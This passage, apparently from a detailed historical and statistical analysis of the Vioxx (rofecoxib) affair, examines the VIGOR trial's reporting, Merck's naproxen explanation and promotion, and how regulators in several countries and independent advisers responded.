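The authors had some grounds for arguing that the three extra heart attacks did not change their conclusions. Including them raises the relative risk from 4.25 to 5.00, and it is statistically significant either way. All three patients were in the group with no need for aspirin, where the relative risk rises from 2.25 to 3.00, but the confidence interval still includes 1 (0.91 to 12.78), so the paper could still have called the difference not significant. Fixing a closing date in advance is also good practice, because it stops a sponsor from choosing the moment when its drug looks best. But the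 paper used a later date for the drug's main benefit than for its main harm and did not tell readers, which is much harder to defend. Once two authors knew about the extra cases, they could have reported them in a single sentence.

Berman thinks the editors were blaming others for their own failure. They had known of the three heart attacks since 2001, when the FDA made them public, but said nothing until 2005. They had also accepted a manuscript with no heart attack counts, a reversed comparison and a theory about naproxen with no cited support. A careful editor could have queried all of these. Citing a report in the *Wall Street Journal*, Berman adds that Curfman himself conceded that lax editing might have helped the authors make misleading claims, and that the journal sold 929,000 reprints, mostly to Merck, for between $697,000 and $836,000. The reprint income doesn't prove that money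 influenced the editing, but the editors could easily have asked for the counts, which would have shown readers that there were 17 heart attacks on Vioxx and 4 on naproxen.

### Could naproxen have prevented 80% of heart attacks?

Merck offered the naproxen explanation when it announced the results in March 2000, and made the case for it in *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information*, its briefing for the committee's February 2001 meeting. The company acknowledged that either a protective effect of naproxen or a clot-promoting effect of rofecoxib could account for the difference, but argued that the evidence as a whole favoured the naproxen explanation.

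Some simple algebra shows how strong the protection would have to be. Suppose that rofecoxib multiplies the risk of a heart attack by $r$, compared with taking nothing, and that naproxen prevents a fraction $n$ of heart attacks. The relative risk in VIGOR is then

$$R=\frac{r}{1-n}.$$

If rofecoxib is harmless, $r$ is 1 and $n=1-1/R$. With 20 heart attacks on rofecoxib and 4 on naproxen, $R$ is 5, so naproxen must have prevented 80% of the heart attacks that would otherwise have happened. Putting the lower end of the confidence interval for $R$ into the same formula gives the smallest protective effect that fits the data.

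| Data | Rofecoxib v naproxen | Protection needed if rofecoxib is harmless | Smallest protection within the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks in the article | 17 v 4 | 76% | 28% |
| All heart attacks | 20 v 4 | 80% | 40% |
| All confirmed serious thrombotic events | 45 v 19 | 58% | 28% |

Worst Pills, Best Pills reports that aspirin lowers cardiovascular risk by 25 to 30% compared with placebo. If naproxen's protective effect explained the VIGOR result, naproxen would be two to three times as effective as aspirin.

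The estimate could be wrong, since it rested on few heart attacks. A reader of the article alone couldn't quite rule out that naproxen's effect was the size of aspirin's. The published upper limit of 0.7 means a 30% reduction, the top of aspirin's range, and the more exact limit, a 28% reduction, falls within that range. With the three missing heart attacks included, the smallest reduction that fits the data is 40%, which is beyond aspirin's range. The three cases therefore weakened Merck's explanation, though they hardly changed the headline result.

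If naproxen prevented 30% of heart attacks and rofecoxib had no effect on them, about ten of the 24 patients who had heart attacks should have been on naproxen. The chance of four or fewer being on naproxen is about 1 in 100. For the 21 heart attacks in the article, the chance is about 3 in 100.

Neither figure is decisive. The gap between the groups was unusually wide for heart attacks, whereas strokes caused by blocked arteries occurred in 0.2% of each group. Choosing the most striking outcome after seeing the results exaggerates the evidence. This is less of a problem for the broader category of thrombotic events, where the results are just compatible with a protective effect as large as aspirin's. The figure of 25 to 30% is also for cardiovascular events in general. If a drug like aspirin prevented somewhat more than 40% of heart attacks alone, the full count would be compatible with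 that effect too.

Naproxen could also have prevented heart attacks while rofecoxib caused them. If naproxen prevented 30% of heart attacks, the best estimate of the risk on rofecoxib is $5\times0.7=3.5$ times the risk on no drug, with an interval from about 1.2 to 14. Using the article's count, the estimate is 3.0, with an interval from just under 1 to about 12. VIGOR therefore left the size of the danger very uncertain. The claim that rofecoxib posed no danger was harder to defend, because it required either an implausibly strong protective effect from naproxen or a run of bad luck.

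Merck had other evidence for its explanation. In its pharmacology studies, naproxen suppressed platelets for the whole time between doses, as aspirin does, while other NSAIDs had weaker or briefer effects. Patients on naproxen in VIGOR also had more bruises and nosebleeds. These findings are good evidence that naproxen interferes with clotting, but they don't show how many heart attacks it prevents.

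Merck's explanation, which was based on platelets, doesn't account for some of the other harms in the trial. Twenty-eight patients on rofecoxib left the trial because of high blood pressure, compared with six on naproxen, and 19 developed heart failure, compared with nine. Rofecoxib could cause heart attacks by raising blood pressure, whatever naproxen's effect on clotting. Bombardier and colleagues found only one patient who had both hypertension and a heart attack recorded as adverse events, so raised blood pressure probably did not account for many of the 20 heart attacks on rofecoxib.

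Merck also treated naproxen as typical of NSAIDs in its effect on the stomach but as an exception in its effect on the heart. It needed the first claim because it wanted the FDA to remove the stomach warning that all NSAIDs carried. Both claims could be true, since drugs in one class can affect the stomach similarly and platelets differently. But each needed evidence from trials with other comparators, and Li doubted the claim about the stomach as well. Patients on rofecoxib in VIGOR had 2.08 stomach events per 100 patient-years, not much below the 2.68 among patients on other NSAIDs in Merck's earlier trials.

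### What outside experts and FDA reviewers made of it

Berman quotes Shari Targum, the FDA medical officer who reviewed the cardiovascular data, as writing that no prospective placebo-controlled trial of naproxen supported Merck's explanation. She also pointed out that a patient choosing between the two drugs on heart safety would prefer naproxen, whichever drug had caused the difference in heart attacks.

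In February 2001, the outside experts on the FDA's advisory committee were more sympathetic to Merck. Alise Reicin, a Merck scientist and one of the trial's authors, told them that the risk on rofecoxib was similar to that on placebo and on NSAIDs that do not affect platelets. Steven Nissen, a cardiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, said there was an unequivocal increase in heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths, and asked whether the rate was very low on naproxen or very high on rofecoxib. He thought naproxen's protection explained at least part of the difference, because heart attacks were about as common in the naproxen group as among aspirin users in a recent trial. The acting chair, Nigel Harris, cautioned that the aspirin figures were not of the same standard as the other data before the committee.

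Nissen's argument has some merit. At the illustrative rate used above for the trials in Merck's application, 0.5 heart attacks per 100 patient-years, each VIGOR group would be expected to have 13 or 14. The naproxen group's four is proportionally further below that than the rofecoxib group's 20 is above it. But nobody knew the right rate for these patients, because VIGOR had no placebo group. At a rate of 0.2, each group would be expected to have about five, which would make the naproxen result ordinary and the rofecoxib result alarming.

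Berman errs in the other direction, arguing that naproxen can't have protected anyone because the curve of cardiovascular events on naproxen rose during the trial. That curve shows the cumulative share of patients who had an event, so it would rise on any drug that didn't prevent every event.

Later evidence went against Merck's explanation. *Cardiovascular and Cerebrovascular Events* (2006), the safety report of a trial in people at risk of Alzheimer's disease, found more cardiovascular and cerebrovascular events on naproxen than on placebo (hazard ratio 1.63, confidence interval 1.04 to 2.55), but the trial used less than half the VIGOR dose and stopped early. In 2005, the FDA officials Jenkins and Seligman concluded in *Analysis and recommendations for Agency action regarding non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* that rofecoxib raised cardiovascular risk compared with placebo.

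### Two published readings in 2001

Two groups tried in 2001 to make up for VIGOR's missing placebo group, and they reached opposite conclusions from largely public or company data.

In August, Debabrata Mukherjee, Nissen and Topol reviewed VIGOR and other recent trials of rofecoxib and celecoxib in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. They compared the rates of cardiovascular events in VIGOR and CLASS, the large celecoxib trial, with those in the placebo groups of large trials of heart disease prevention. The rates were similar in VIGOR and CLASS, and higher in both than in the placebo groups. They saw evidence of a "potential increase in cardiovascular event rates" with both drugs and urged caution in patients at risk of heart disease (quoted in Waxman, 2005, *The Marketing of Vioxx to Physicians*).

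The weakness of this method is that it compared different kinds of patients. Rheumatoid arthritis raises the risk of heart disease, so people in VIGOR might have had more heart attacks than healthy volunteers whatever they took. Nissen had made the same kind of comparison across trials in February to suggest that naproxen was protective. The August article claimed only a potential increase in risk and called for trials to settle the question.

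With Merck's support, Marvin Konstam and colleagues pooled the company's own rofecoxib trials and compared the drug separately with placebo, naproxen and other NSAIDs. Merck had already given the advisory committee a similar pooled analysis. It included VIGOR, the eight osteoarthritis trials from the original application, with 5,435 patients, and two unfinished trials in which about 2,000 people with early Alzheimer's disease took either rofecoxib or placebo. Merck found a significant difference only between rofecoxib and naproxen. Konstam and colleagues also found no excess of events with rofecoxib compared with placebo or the other NSAIDs.

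This approach had the advantage of comparing patients within the same trials, where random assignment had made the groups alike. The Alzheimer's trials also supplied the placebo comparison that VIGOR lacked. If rofecoxib had caused a fivefold increase in heart attacks at every dose, those trials should have shown some sign of it.

Pooling can hide a smaller effect or one that depends on the dose. Suppose that rofecoxib doubles the risk at high doses but doesn't change it at low doses, and that a fifth of the patient-years in the pool are at high doses. The pooled relative risk would be 1.2. By the formula used earlier, researchers would need about 940 heart attacks to have an 80% chance of detecting that, compared with 65 for a doubled risk. At the February meeting, FDA reviewers expressed "serious concerns" about combining trials of different lengths and doses, and pointed out that none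 of the earlier trials was large enough to detect a difference in serious thrombotic events.

In ADVANTAGE, another Merck trial in osteoarthritis, FDA reviewers saw a trend towards more heart attacks on rofecoxib than on naproxen, but this comparison could not show whether rofecoxib raised the risk or naproxen lowered it. Study 090 compared rofecoxib with nabumetone, so naproxen could not explain its unfavourable result. However, the trial had only six events, too few to refute Merck's explanation of VIGOR.

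### The card for doctors

Most doctors saw a simpler version of the evidence. On 28 April 2000, a month after it announced the VIGOR results, Merck gave a folded pamphlet called the Cardiovascular Card to the more than 3,000 representatives who visited doctors to promote Vioxx. Henry Waxman, then a Democratic congressman, described the card in a memorandum to fellow Democrats on a House committee that had obtained more than 20,000 pages of Merck's documents.

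According to Waxman, the card presented pooled results from the osteoarthritis trials that preceded approval and did not mention VIGOR. In those results, patients on Vioxx were 11 times less likely to die than patients on older NSAIDs and 8 times less likely to die of cardiovascular causes. In May 2001, after the *New York Times* reported doubts about the drug, Merck told its staff to read the cardiovascular comparison aloud to doctors. The rates of cardiovascular death were 0.1 on Vioxx, 0.8 on older NSAIDs and 0 on placebo.

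The zero should have made a doctor suspicious, because by that measure placebo patients did better than patients on Vioxx, yet elsewhere on the card they had more than twice as many heart attacks. Such contradictions are common when there are only a handful of events, and Merck printed neither the counts nor any test of significance. Merck also seems to have overstated the amount of data. The card referred to 3,595 *patient-years* on Vioxx, but the research abstract it cited described 3,595 *patients* treated for an average of five and a half months, or about 1,650 patient-years. An FDA medical reviewer told the committee's staff in 2005 that it would be "ridiculous" to show doctors mortality comparisons from those trials.

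Merck also restricted what its representatives could say about VIGOR. In February 2001 the advisory committee agreed that doctors should know about the excess cardiovascular events. The next day Merck sent a bulletin telling its staff not to bring up the meeting or the trial. If a doctor asked, they were to reply that they could not discuss the study because it was not in the label. Waxman argues that this misstated the law, which allowed representatives to discuss safety evidence outside the label. A Merck memo from July 2000 had urged the sales force to "STOP defending" Vioxx and sell its power to relieve pain.

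Waxman was writing for one party, and he acknowledged that he couldn't say whether Merck's conduct was unusual without documents from other companies. The bulletins also show only what Merck told its staff to do, and some representatives may have been more open with doctors they knew well. But the instructions are specific and consistent over more than a year. Merck answered the *New York Times* with a press release on the drug's "favorable cardiovascular safety", and the FDA later called the release's title "simply incomprehensible" in a warning letter.

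Doctors who wanted more information could send Merck a written question. In at least one reply, in March 2001, the company's medical department included the card's mortality table but left out the placebo column.

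## What each regulator did between VIGOR and the withdrawal

Merck told its sales representatives not to discuss VIGOR because its results were not in the label. When doctors learned about the heart attacks therefore depended partly on when regulators changed the label, which took 21 months in the United States. Agencies in Europe, Canada and Australia also warned doctors before the withdrawal. All of these agencies knew about the heart attacks in VIGOR, but they decided that the trial did not justify removing the drug and issued cautions of varying strength instead.

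### The FDA, from submission to label

Merck submitted VIGOR to the FDA on 29 June 2000 because it wanted the agency to drop the stomach warning and approve Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis. Berman dates the application to 2001, and some accounts say February 2001, which is when the advisory committee met. The FDA's own chronology gives June 2000, according to *医薬品安全性情報 Vol.2 No.19* (2004), in which Japan's National Institute of Health Sciences summarizes foreign regulators' statements.

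Targum, the FDA's reviewer of the heart data, finished her memorandum on 1 February 2001, seven months after the submission. She wrote that the FDA could hardly put VIGOR's results in the label without describing the heart findings, in the account of the trial and under Warnings, the section for more serious hazards. Merck's defenders argued that Vioxx prevented more stomach bleeds than it caused heart attacks. Gurkirpal Singh, a Stanford rheumatologist who had given lectures sponsored by Merck, told the Senate Finance Committee that Targum's review had already shown that this was untrue.

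A week after Targum's memorandum, the Arthritis Advisory Committee met to discuss Celebrex on 7 February and Vioxx on 8 February. The FDA asked what the label should tell doctors about the stomach and the heart, whether patients should take low-dose aspirin with Vioxx, how to weigh the drug's benefit against its risk, and whether it needed more study. Members agreed that Vioxx was easier on the stomach than older NSAIDs. On the heart, Nissen suggested telling doctors that patients on naproxen had had fewer cardiovascular events than patients on Vioxx, which was accurate and left the cause open. He also urged the committee to be "very cautious" about the label, to avoid overstating the risk, and he thought the data could not support any advice about aspirin.

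Nissen asked the meeting whether Vioxx caused more heart attacks than a placebo, and nobody could answer. The rheumatologist David Wofsy remarked that "further studies are always warranted". Berman complains that this turned a specific need into a platitude, and that the committee never told the FDA to demand a trial. Kweder told the senators that the committee had recommended that the FDA collect more information about the risk. Both accounts can be right, because a committee can ask for more information without asking for a placebo-controlled trial by a certain date.

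Berman also objects to the committee's membership. Seven of its ten invited experts had interests in the companies whose drugs they were assessing, and in most cases the FDA did not disclose what those interests were. The complaint is fair, though it doesn't show that the interests changed the advice. Berman also claims that the members with financial ties voted to approve Vioxx, but he has confused two panels. The newspaper report he cites appeared in February 2005 and concerned a panel that voted that month on whether COX-2 inhibitors should be on sale. Nobody asked the February 2001 committee to approve Vioxx, which had already been on the market for nearly two years.

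In September 2001, the FDA's advertising division sent Merck its warning letter for playing down VIGOR's findings when promoting Vioxx. The division pointed out that the naproxen explanation was hypothetical and that Merck had presented it as fact. By then the FDA had known the trial's results for more than a year, but it had not yet added the findings to the label.

The new label came on 11 April 2002, 14 months after the committee met. According to Kweder, it described the higher risk of cardiovascular events, including heart attacks, compared with naproxen. It also included 14 months of data from a placebo-controlled trial in Alzheimer's disease, which had found no increase, and it advised against long-term use of the 50 mg dose. At the same time, the FDA approved a new use for the drug, at 25 mg for rheumatoid arthritis, on the basis of other trials.

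Singh thought that Merck had won the negotiation. The FDA put the heart findings under Precautions rather than under Warnings, where Targum had wanted them. The label included a statement that Vioxx was no substitute for aspirin in preventing heart disease, and Singh asked whether any doctor had ever prescribed it for that. He thought the statement implied that Vioxx merely lacked a benefit. He also objected that the label included the reassuring Alzheimer's data but nothing from Studies 085 and 090, where the trend was unfavourable.

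The FDA had a reasonable defence on that last point, because the Alzheimer's trials were far longer than Study 090. But Singh added that nearly twice as many patients had died on Vioxx as on placebo in the Alzheimer's trials, and that the label did not mention this. That omission is harder to defend, even if the FDA believed the difference was due to chance.

Graham testified that the new label had "absolutely no effect" on how often doctors prescribed the high dose. He thought the FDA should have banned that dose. The FDA had left it on sale for short-term pain, with advice to take it for no more than five days. A ban would have protected patients whose doctors never read the label, but it would also have removed one of many treatments for acute pain.

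For the next two years the FDA required Merck to submit heart data from its ongoing trials, followed published studies of patient records, and paid for part of one such study. It also later expanded the drug's approved uses to include rheumatoid arthritis in adults and children, according to an FDA notice, *Vioxx (rofecoxib)* (2004). Graham dates the approval for children to August 2004, about six weeks before the withdrawal.

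The FDA and Graham gave conflicting accounts of the final weeks. On the day of the withdrawal, the FDA stated that it had been carefully reviewing recent studies to decide whether the label needed another change. Graham described a meeting on 22 September, eight days earlier, at which senior managers saw no remaining safety problem with Vioxx. He said one of them asked why he had studied the matter at all. Both the agency and Graham had reputations to protect. The agency may well have been reading the new studies, but its decision in August to approve the drug for children suggests that it didn't expect them to change much.

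### What the FDA could order before and after 2007

Singh blamed the slow label change on the law. He told the senators that the FDA negotiated labels with drug companies, and that a company could stall if it disagreed. He wanted Congress to let the agency decide matters of public safety on its own, as a court does.

The FDA could refuse to approve a new drug, or a new use for an old one, and it could withdraw an approval after offering the company a hearing. Between approval and withdrawal, it relied largely on persuasion. It could not directly order a company to use particular wording in a label. It could require further trials of an approved drug only in special cases, such as when the drug had been approved early on provisional evidence or when the studies were in children. Otherwise it asked the company to promise a study and depended on the company to finish it.

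Singh said that a study of Vioxx in 30,000 patients was announced in November 2001 but apparently never started. He also quoted a slide, reported by the *New York Times*, from a meeting of Merck executives about a possible trial of heart risk: "At present, there is no compelling marketing need for such a study." The FDA could not have ordered Merck to run the trial.

Kweder overstated the FDA's role when she told the senators that Merck's decision to withdraw the drug resulted from the agency's vigilance in requiring long-term outcome trials. Merck had begun its trials in Alzheimer's disease, prostate cancer and colon polyps to find new uses for the drug, and the FDA made sure that they recorded heart events properly. This helped, because one of those trials eventually confirmed the risk. But the agency had to wait for a trial with another purpose, and Singh called it a "lucky break" that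 the trial detected the risk at all.

Congress passed the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act in September 2007. The FDA can now order a company to run a study or trial after approval if there are signs of a serious risk. It must first find that its reporting and monitoring systems would not be enough, and it can require a clinical trial only if a less demanding kind of study would not be enough either. It can also restrict how a company distributes a drug and who may prescribe it, and it can fine companies that don't comply.

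The Act also set a timetable for safety changes to labels. When the FDA tells a company that a label needs new safety information, the company has 30 days to propose wording or explain why it disagrees. Discussions may last another 30 days. The FDA then has 15 days to issue an order, and the company has 15 more to comply. Without an extension or an appeal, the process takes about three months.

Three months is much better than the 14 that passed between the committee's meeting and the new label. But the timetable begins only when the FDA has made a decision, so it would not have shortened the seven months that Targum's review took. Officials must also believe a signal before they will use the Act's powers. Managers who saw no problem in September 2004 would not have ordered a trial even if they had been able to.

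The FDA also had more influence in 2001 than Singh's account implies. Merck wanted approval for rheumatoid arthritis, and the agency could have withheld it until the company agreed to stronger wording or began a trial of heart risk. It could also have issued a public health advisory without anyone's permission, as it did on the day of the withdrawal. The old law probably explains much of the delay after February 2001, but not why the FDA approved a second major use of the drug while the question of heart attacks was still open.

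### Britain and the European class review

Britain was the first EU country to authorise Vioxx, according to the European Medicines Agency, so the other member states had started from the British assessors' report.

On the day of the withdrawal, Gordon Duff, chair of the British regulator's expert panel, the Committee on Safety of Medicines, wrote to doctors to explain what it had done. According to NIHS's summary of his letter, the committee had reviewed COX-2 inhibitors repeatedly since 2000 because of evidence that they might raise cardiovascular risk. It believed that these drugs, which do not affect platelets, lacked the protection that some older NSAIDs such as naproxen were thought to give. Nobody had yet established that the drugs also raised the risk of clots, but because this was possible, the regulator had revised the product information and patient leaflets.

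That was close to the naproxen explanation. The British experts considered it settled that Vioxx did not protect the heart, but speculative that the drug itself caused harm, although naproxen alone could hardly account for all of VIGOR's results. Still, the committee acted on the possibility of harm before anyone had proved it.

The broader EU-wide review was an Article 31 referral, a procedure in which the European agency's scientific committee examines a question for all the member states. The committee considered the effects of five COX-2 inhibitors (celecoxib, etoricoxib, parecoxib, rofecoxib and valdecoxib) on the stomach and gut, the heart and blood vessels, and the skin, to decide whether the drugs' benefits still outweighed their risks.

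The European review of COX-2 inhibitors finished in November 2003 and concluded, on the data then available, that the drugs' benefits outweighed their risks. It advised particular caution in patients with a history of stomach or heart problems and in those taking aspirin, and it told companies to add or strengthen warnings. According to the European Medicines Agency, the recommendations applied to all five substances, whether they had been licensed nationally or centrally. The agency did not publish the outcome for the nationally licensed drugs, including rofecoxib (Vioxx), until June 2004, less than four months before Merck withdrew Vioxx.

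By November 2003 the evidence included VIGOR, the ADVANTAGE trial and several studies of patient records. APPROVe, the placebo-controlled trial that led to the withdrawal, was still running. A committee could reasonably have judged the case against rofecoxib unproven.

The review covered the whole class, however, which made a firm answer about rofecoxib less likely. CLASS, the main celecoxib trial, found no more cardiovascular events on celecoxib than on older NSAIDs. Langton and colleagues give figures of 0.9% of patients on celecoxib and 1.0% on ibuprofen or diclofenac. VIGOR had found twice as many events on rofecoxib as on naproxen. A class review can easily treat the worst result as an exception, or apply one mild caution to drugs that may carry quite different risks. It was reasonable to consider the drugs together, since they shared a mechanism and a hazard in one might well have turned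 up in the others. But a doctor who read the new warnings would not have learned that the evidence against rofecoxib was stronger than that against celecoxib.

"Overall benefit in the target population" is also an average. A drug can suit a patient with a healthy heart and a history of bleeding ulcers but be a bad choice for one with angina and a low risk of ulcers. The committee dealt with this by advising caution and close follow-up, but it didn't tell doctors to stop prescribing the drugs to people with heart disease.

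### The House of Commons inquiry

Six months after the withdrawal, Britain's House of Commons Health Committee published a much harsher assessment in *The Influence of the Pharmaceutical Industry* (2005). It was the first major select committee inquiry into the drug industry in almost a century. The committee concluded that over-prescription of Vioxx and Celebrex had been linked to thousands of deaths, and blamed inadequate licensing, inadequate monitoring after licensing and excessive promotion to doctors. It added that the manufacturers were known to have suppressed some trials of these drugs in the United States and "may have done the same in the UK", though the claim about the UK was only a suspicion.

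The MPs mainly criticised the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the British regulator. They found that it had not examined licensing data thoroughly enough and that it was too close to the industry, with which it shared policy goals, frequent meetings and staff. It also had to compete with other European agencies for applications, because under mutual recognition a company picks the country that assesses its drug first, and that country's agency gets the work. Merck picked Britain for Vioxx. Competition gave British regulators an incentive to be lenient, but nobody has shown that it made their 1999 assessment more lenient.

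The committee recommended a fundamental review of the MHRA and better public access to the material the agency considers before licensing a drug. Its report is limited as a history of the Vioxx decisions because the MPs drew many of their examples from antidepressants and the MHRA did not exist until April 2003. An earlier agency was responsible for the 1999 licence and the first response to VIGOR.

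In its *Government Response to the Health Committee's Report* (September 2005), the UK government promised to review the MHRA's progress "in due course", which was much less than the MPs had asked for. It pointed instead to European legislation due to take full effect that October. Under that legislation, companies would have to give regulators any new information relevant to a medicine's benefits and risks, and national agencies would have to publish summaries of the trials behind each licence. The MPs had also wanted companies to publish full trial results as a condition of a licence, but the government replied that this would require a change in European law.

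Publishing assessments would have helped outsiders check the 1999 approval of Vioxx. The duty to supply new information would probably have made less difference after 2000, because VIGOR's results were already public. European regulators lacked a trial that would let them interpret those results. The government said that the MHRA had held 117 meetings with companies in 2004 to advise them on trial design. The MPs saw such frequent contact as part of the problem, but it could also lead to better trials if the agency asked for comparisons the company would rather avoid.

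### Canada and Australia

In 2002, at about the same time as the new American label, Health Canada issued an advisory based on VIGOR, warning of a possible increase in cardiovascular events. It then revised the Canadian label to include the trial's findings and to advise caution in patients with a history of heart disease. After that it monitored all COX-2 inhibitors for stomach and heart problems, according to NIHS's record of the Canadian statement of September 2004. Canadian doctors still wrote 3.3 million prescriptions for Vioxx in 2003, when it was the country's tenth best-selling medicine.

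In October 2003, Australia's regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, used its bulletin on adverse drug reactions to warn doctors of growing evidence that rofecoxib raised the risk of heart disease and stroke. NIHS's Japanese translation gives the doses concerned as 25 mg a day or more. If the translation is exact, the warning covered the daily dose Australia had approved for arthritis, 25 mg, and so went further than the American label, which singled out the 50 mg dose.

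Langton and colleagues write that regulators in Australia and abroad had been willing to accept that naproxen's protective effect explained the VIGOR results. The bulletin suggests that by late 2003 the Australian regulators no longer fully accepted this explanation. They had taken more than three and a half years to say so, and even then they left the decision to individual doctors.

On 7 September 2004 Merck's Australian company faxed the same doctors a "Dear Doctor" letter to reassure them that rofecoxib was safe for the heart. Graham had presented his unfavourable results at a conference in France two weeks earlier, so the letter may have been a reply to the publicity. Merck withdrew the drug 23 days after the letter. The decisive trial results reached the company's management only later in September, so whoever wrote the letter may have believed it. But when it was sent, VIGOR was already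 four years old and the regulator had issued its own warning nearly a year earlier.

### Japan, and whether every regulator failed

Japan, unlike many other countries, had not approved Vioxx when Merck withdrew it. On 1 October 2004 NIHS listed rofecoxib as on sale abroad but, in Japan, as "Phase III discontinued". Phase III trials are the large trials a company normally completes before it applies for a licence.

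Nothing in the listing suggests that Japanese officials had spotted the danger. Merck stopped all its trials of rofecoxib worldwide on 30 September, one day before the date of the entry, so the Japanese trials may well have ended for the same reason as the others. An agency can't refuse a drug before the company has applied for approval, and companies don't normally apply while a drug is still in Phase III.

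The history of celecoxib also points to timing. Its makers applied for a Japanese licence on 17 December 2002, four years after the Americans had approved it. PMDA's *審査報告書* (2006), the assessment by Japan's Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency, is dated 10 October 2006. Japan approved the drug soon afterwards, even though the withdrawal of Vioxx was widely known by then, so the Japanese authorities evidently had no objection to COX-2 inhibitors as such. Companies brought them to Japan later, and the review took nearly four years.

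Japan's slowness may have partly reflected caution. Japan traditionally expected trials in Japanese patients, and the resulting delay spared them Vioxx even though regulators had not detected its heart risk. The same demand for local evidence would have delayed a lifesaving drug just as long.

The American, British, Canadian and Australian regulators and the European committee all learned of VIGOR and left Vioxx on sale until Merck withdrew it. But Vioxx was sold in more than 80 countries, and the actions of these few well-funded agencies are weak evidence of what regulators elsewhere did.

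### Advisers who did not license drugs

Some official and independent bodies were much quicker to tell doctors to limit their use of these drugs. In July 2001 the National Institute for Clinical Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service on which treatments to use, recommended against routine use of COX-2 inhibitors in arthritis. It recommended them only for patients at high risk of serious stomach complications, such as people aged 65 and over. It also advised against routinely preferring them in patients with heart disease. The European review gave much vaguer advice on that point more than two years later.

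NICE worked mainly from published trials and the manufacturers' submissions. The House of Commons committee noted that NICE can't give accurate guidance if companies keep unfavourable results out of print. The VIGOR article, for example, left out three heart attacks. NICE still reached a cautious conclusion, because it only had to decide which patients gained enough from Vioxx to justify choosing it over older, cheaper drugs, and it could do that without knowing whether Vioxx caused heart attacks. Its guidance had limited influence on prescribing. Some 400,000 people in Britain were taking Vioxx when it was withdrawn, and they can hardly all have been at high risk of a bleeding ulcer.

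The Therapeutics Initiative, a group at the University of British Columbia that reviews drug evidence for doctors, did use unpublished results. Around the start of 2002, it compared the journal articles on VIGOR and CLASS with the FDA's reviews, which were on the agency's website. The FDA's figures for VIGOR showed that patients on rofecoxib had more serious adverse events in total than patients on naproxen, a result missing from the published article. The group concluded that the drug's benefit to the stomach did not make it better overall. British Columbia's public drug plan, which draws on the group's advice, restricted its coverage of COX-2 inhibitors.

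James Wright, a pharmacologist at the same university, argued in 2002 that these drugs should keep their licences only if their makers could show they were safe. He wanted trials comparing them with an ordinary NSAID such as ibuprofen. These trials would have tested whether the new drugs were worth using, but they could have missed a risk that both kinds of drug shared. In France, the independent drug bulletin *Prescrire* had been unimpressed since 2000, when it found no convincing evidence that rofecoxib improved on older NSAIDs.

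These advisers had no better trials than the regulators, and the Canadian group relied on the FDA's own reviews. They differed from the regulators in where they put the burden of proof. A regulator that wants to remove an approved drug has to show that it does more harm than good, and in 2001 nobody could show that about Vioxx. A body advising doctors or a health service can recommend the old drug until there is proof that the new one is better. Because Vioxx relieved pain no better than its rivals, the advisers' case was much easier to make.

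The next table compares the regulators. In their 2004 statements, the other agencies did not say when they received the VIGOR results, so the last column counts from March 2000, when Merck announced them.

| Regulator | Access to VIGOR | Conclusion | Action before the withdrawal | Months from March 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Submitted 29 June 2000 | More heart events than on naproxen, cause unsettled | Warning letter on promotion, September 2001; new label, 11 April 2002 | 25 (label) |
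| United Kingdom | Date not stated; repeated reviews from 2000 | No protective effect; further clotting risk possible but not established | Revised product information and patient leaflets | Not stated |
| European Union | Date not stated; class review ended November 2003 | Benefits outweighed risks | Added or strengthened warnings, with caution for patients with heart disease | 44 |
| Canada | Date not stated; advisory based on VIGOR | Possible increase in risk | Advisory in 2002, then a revised label | 22–33 |
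| Australia | Date not stated | Growing evidence of increased risk | Bulletin to doctors, October 2003 | 43 |
| Japan | Rofecoxib not licensed | None published | None needed; trials stopped by 1 October 2004 | Not applicable |

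## Doctors' reports and patient records as evidence Merck did not supply

Merck designed and ran VIGOR, the trial from which regulators learned about the heart attacks. Two other kinds of evidence could come from outside the company. Doctors and patients send regulators spontaneous reports, which are voluntary reports of suspected harm from a medicine. Health services and insurers keep records of which medicines people take and which illnesses they get, so researchers can compare users of a drug with non-users. Spontaneous reports gave regulators almost no warning about Vioxx. Patient records could have given some, though later and less clearly than studies done with hindsight suggest.

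### Why doctors seldom suspected the painkiller

For a spontaneous report to be made, somebody has to suspect a link between an illness and a drug and take the trouble to report it. This works well when the illness is unusual. Graham told the Senate Finance Committee that reports of ischaemic colitis, a bowel injury caused by poor blood supply, came "pouring into" MedWatch, the FDA's reporting scheme, from patients on the bowel drug Lotronex.

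A heart attack in a 74-year-old with arthritis is unsurprising. The patient may smoke or have high blood pressure, and rheumatoid arthritis itself raises the risk. *The Tell-Tale Heart*, a 2007 paper on monitoring health databases, judged it very unlikely that a doctor in the early 2000s would have linked a heart attack to rofecoxib and reported it.

Even a doctor who suspected Vioxx would have had little evidence from individual patients, because nothing about a patient shows whether the drug caused their heart attack. If a drug multiplies the risk of heart attack by $r$, it causes a fraction $(r-1)/r$ of the heart attacks among its users. That is half of them if the drug doubles the risk, and a third if it raises the risk by 50%. With a 50% increase, a doctor who always attributed the heart attack to something else would be right two times out of three.

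A regulator also cannot easily spot excess heart attacks by counting reports. Suppose that 2 million users would have one heart attack per 100 patient-years without the drug, or 20,000 a year. If doctors reported one in a thousand, the regulator would receive 20 reports a year, or 40 if the drug doubled the risk. Nobody could tell whether 40 was too many without knowing how many people took the drug and how many heart attacks went unreported. Reports of a rare illness are easier to interpret. If it normally strikes one person in a million each year, the same users should have two cases, so 20 reports would be alarming.

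Moslemzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 90% of serious drug reactions go unreported. Psaty told the senators that MedWatch could provide information only about rare, serious side effects unrelated to the condition the drug treats. By that standard, it could not provide information about heart attacks, which are common.

### Four years between two databases

In *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018) compared spontaneous reports with European health records by reconstructing what an analyst would have seen in each source, quarter by quarter.

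Patadia and colleagues took their reports from VigiBase, the World Health Organization's collection of more than nine million reports from over 100 countries. Such reports don't show how many people took a drug, so analysts compare proportions. If heart attacks make up a much larger share of the reports about one drug than of reports in general, that counts as a signal. Patadia and colleagues required the lower end of a 90% interval around the ratio of these shares to reach 2. For rofecoxib, it reached 2 in the fourth quarter of 2004, just after Merck had withdrawn the drug, and rose to 48 by 2006.

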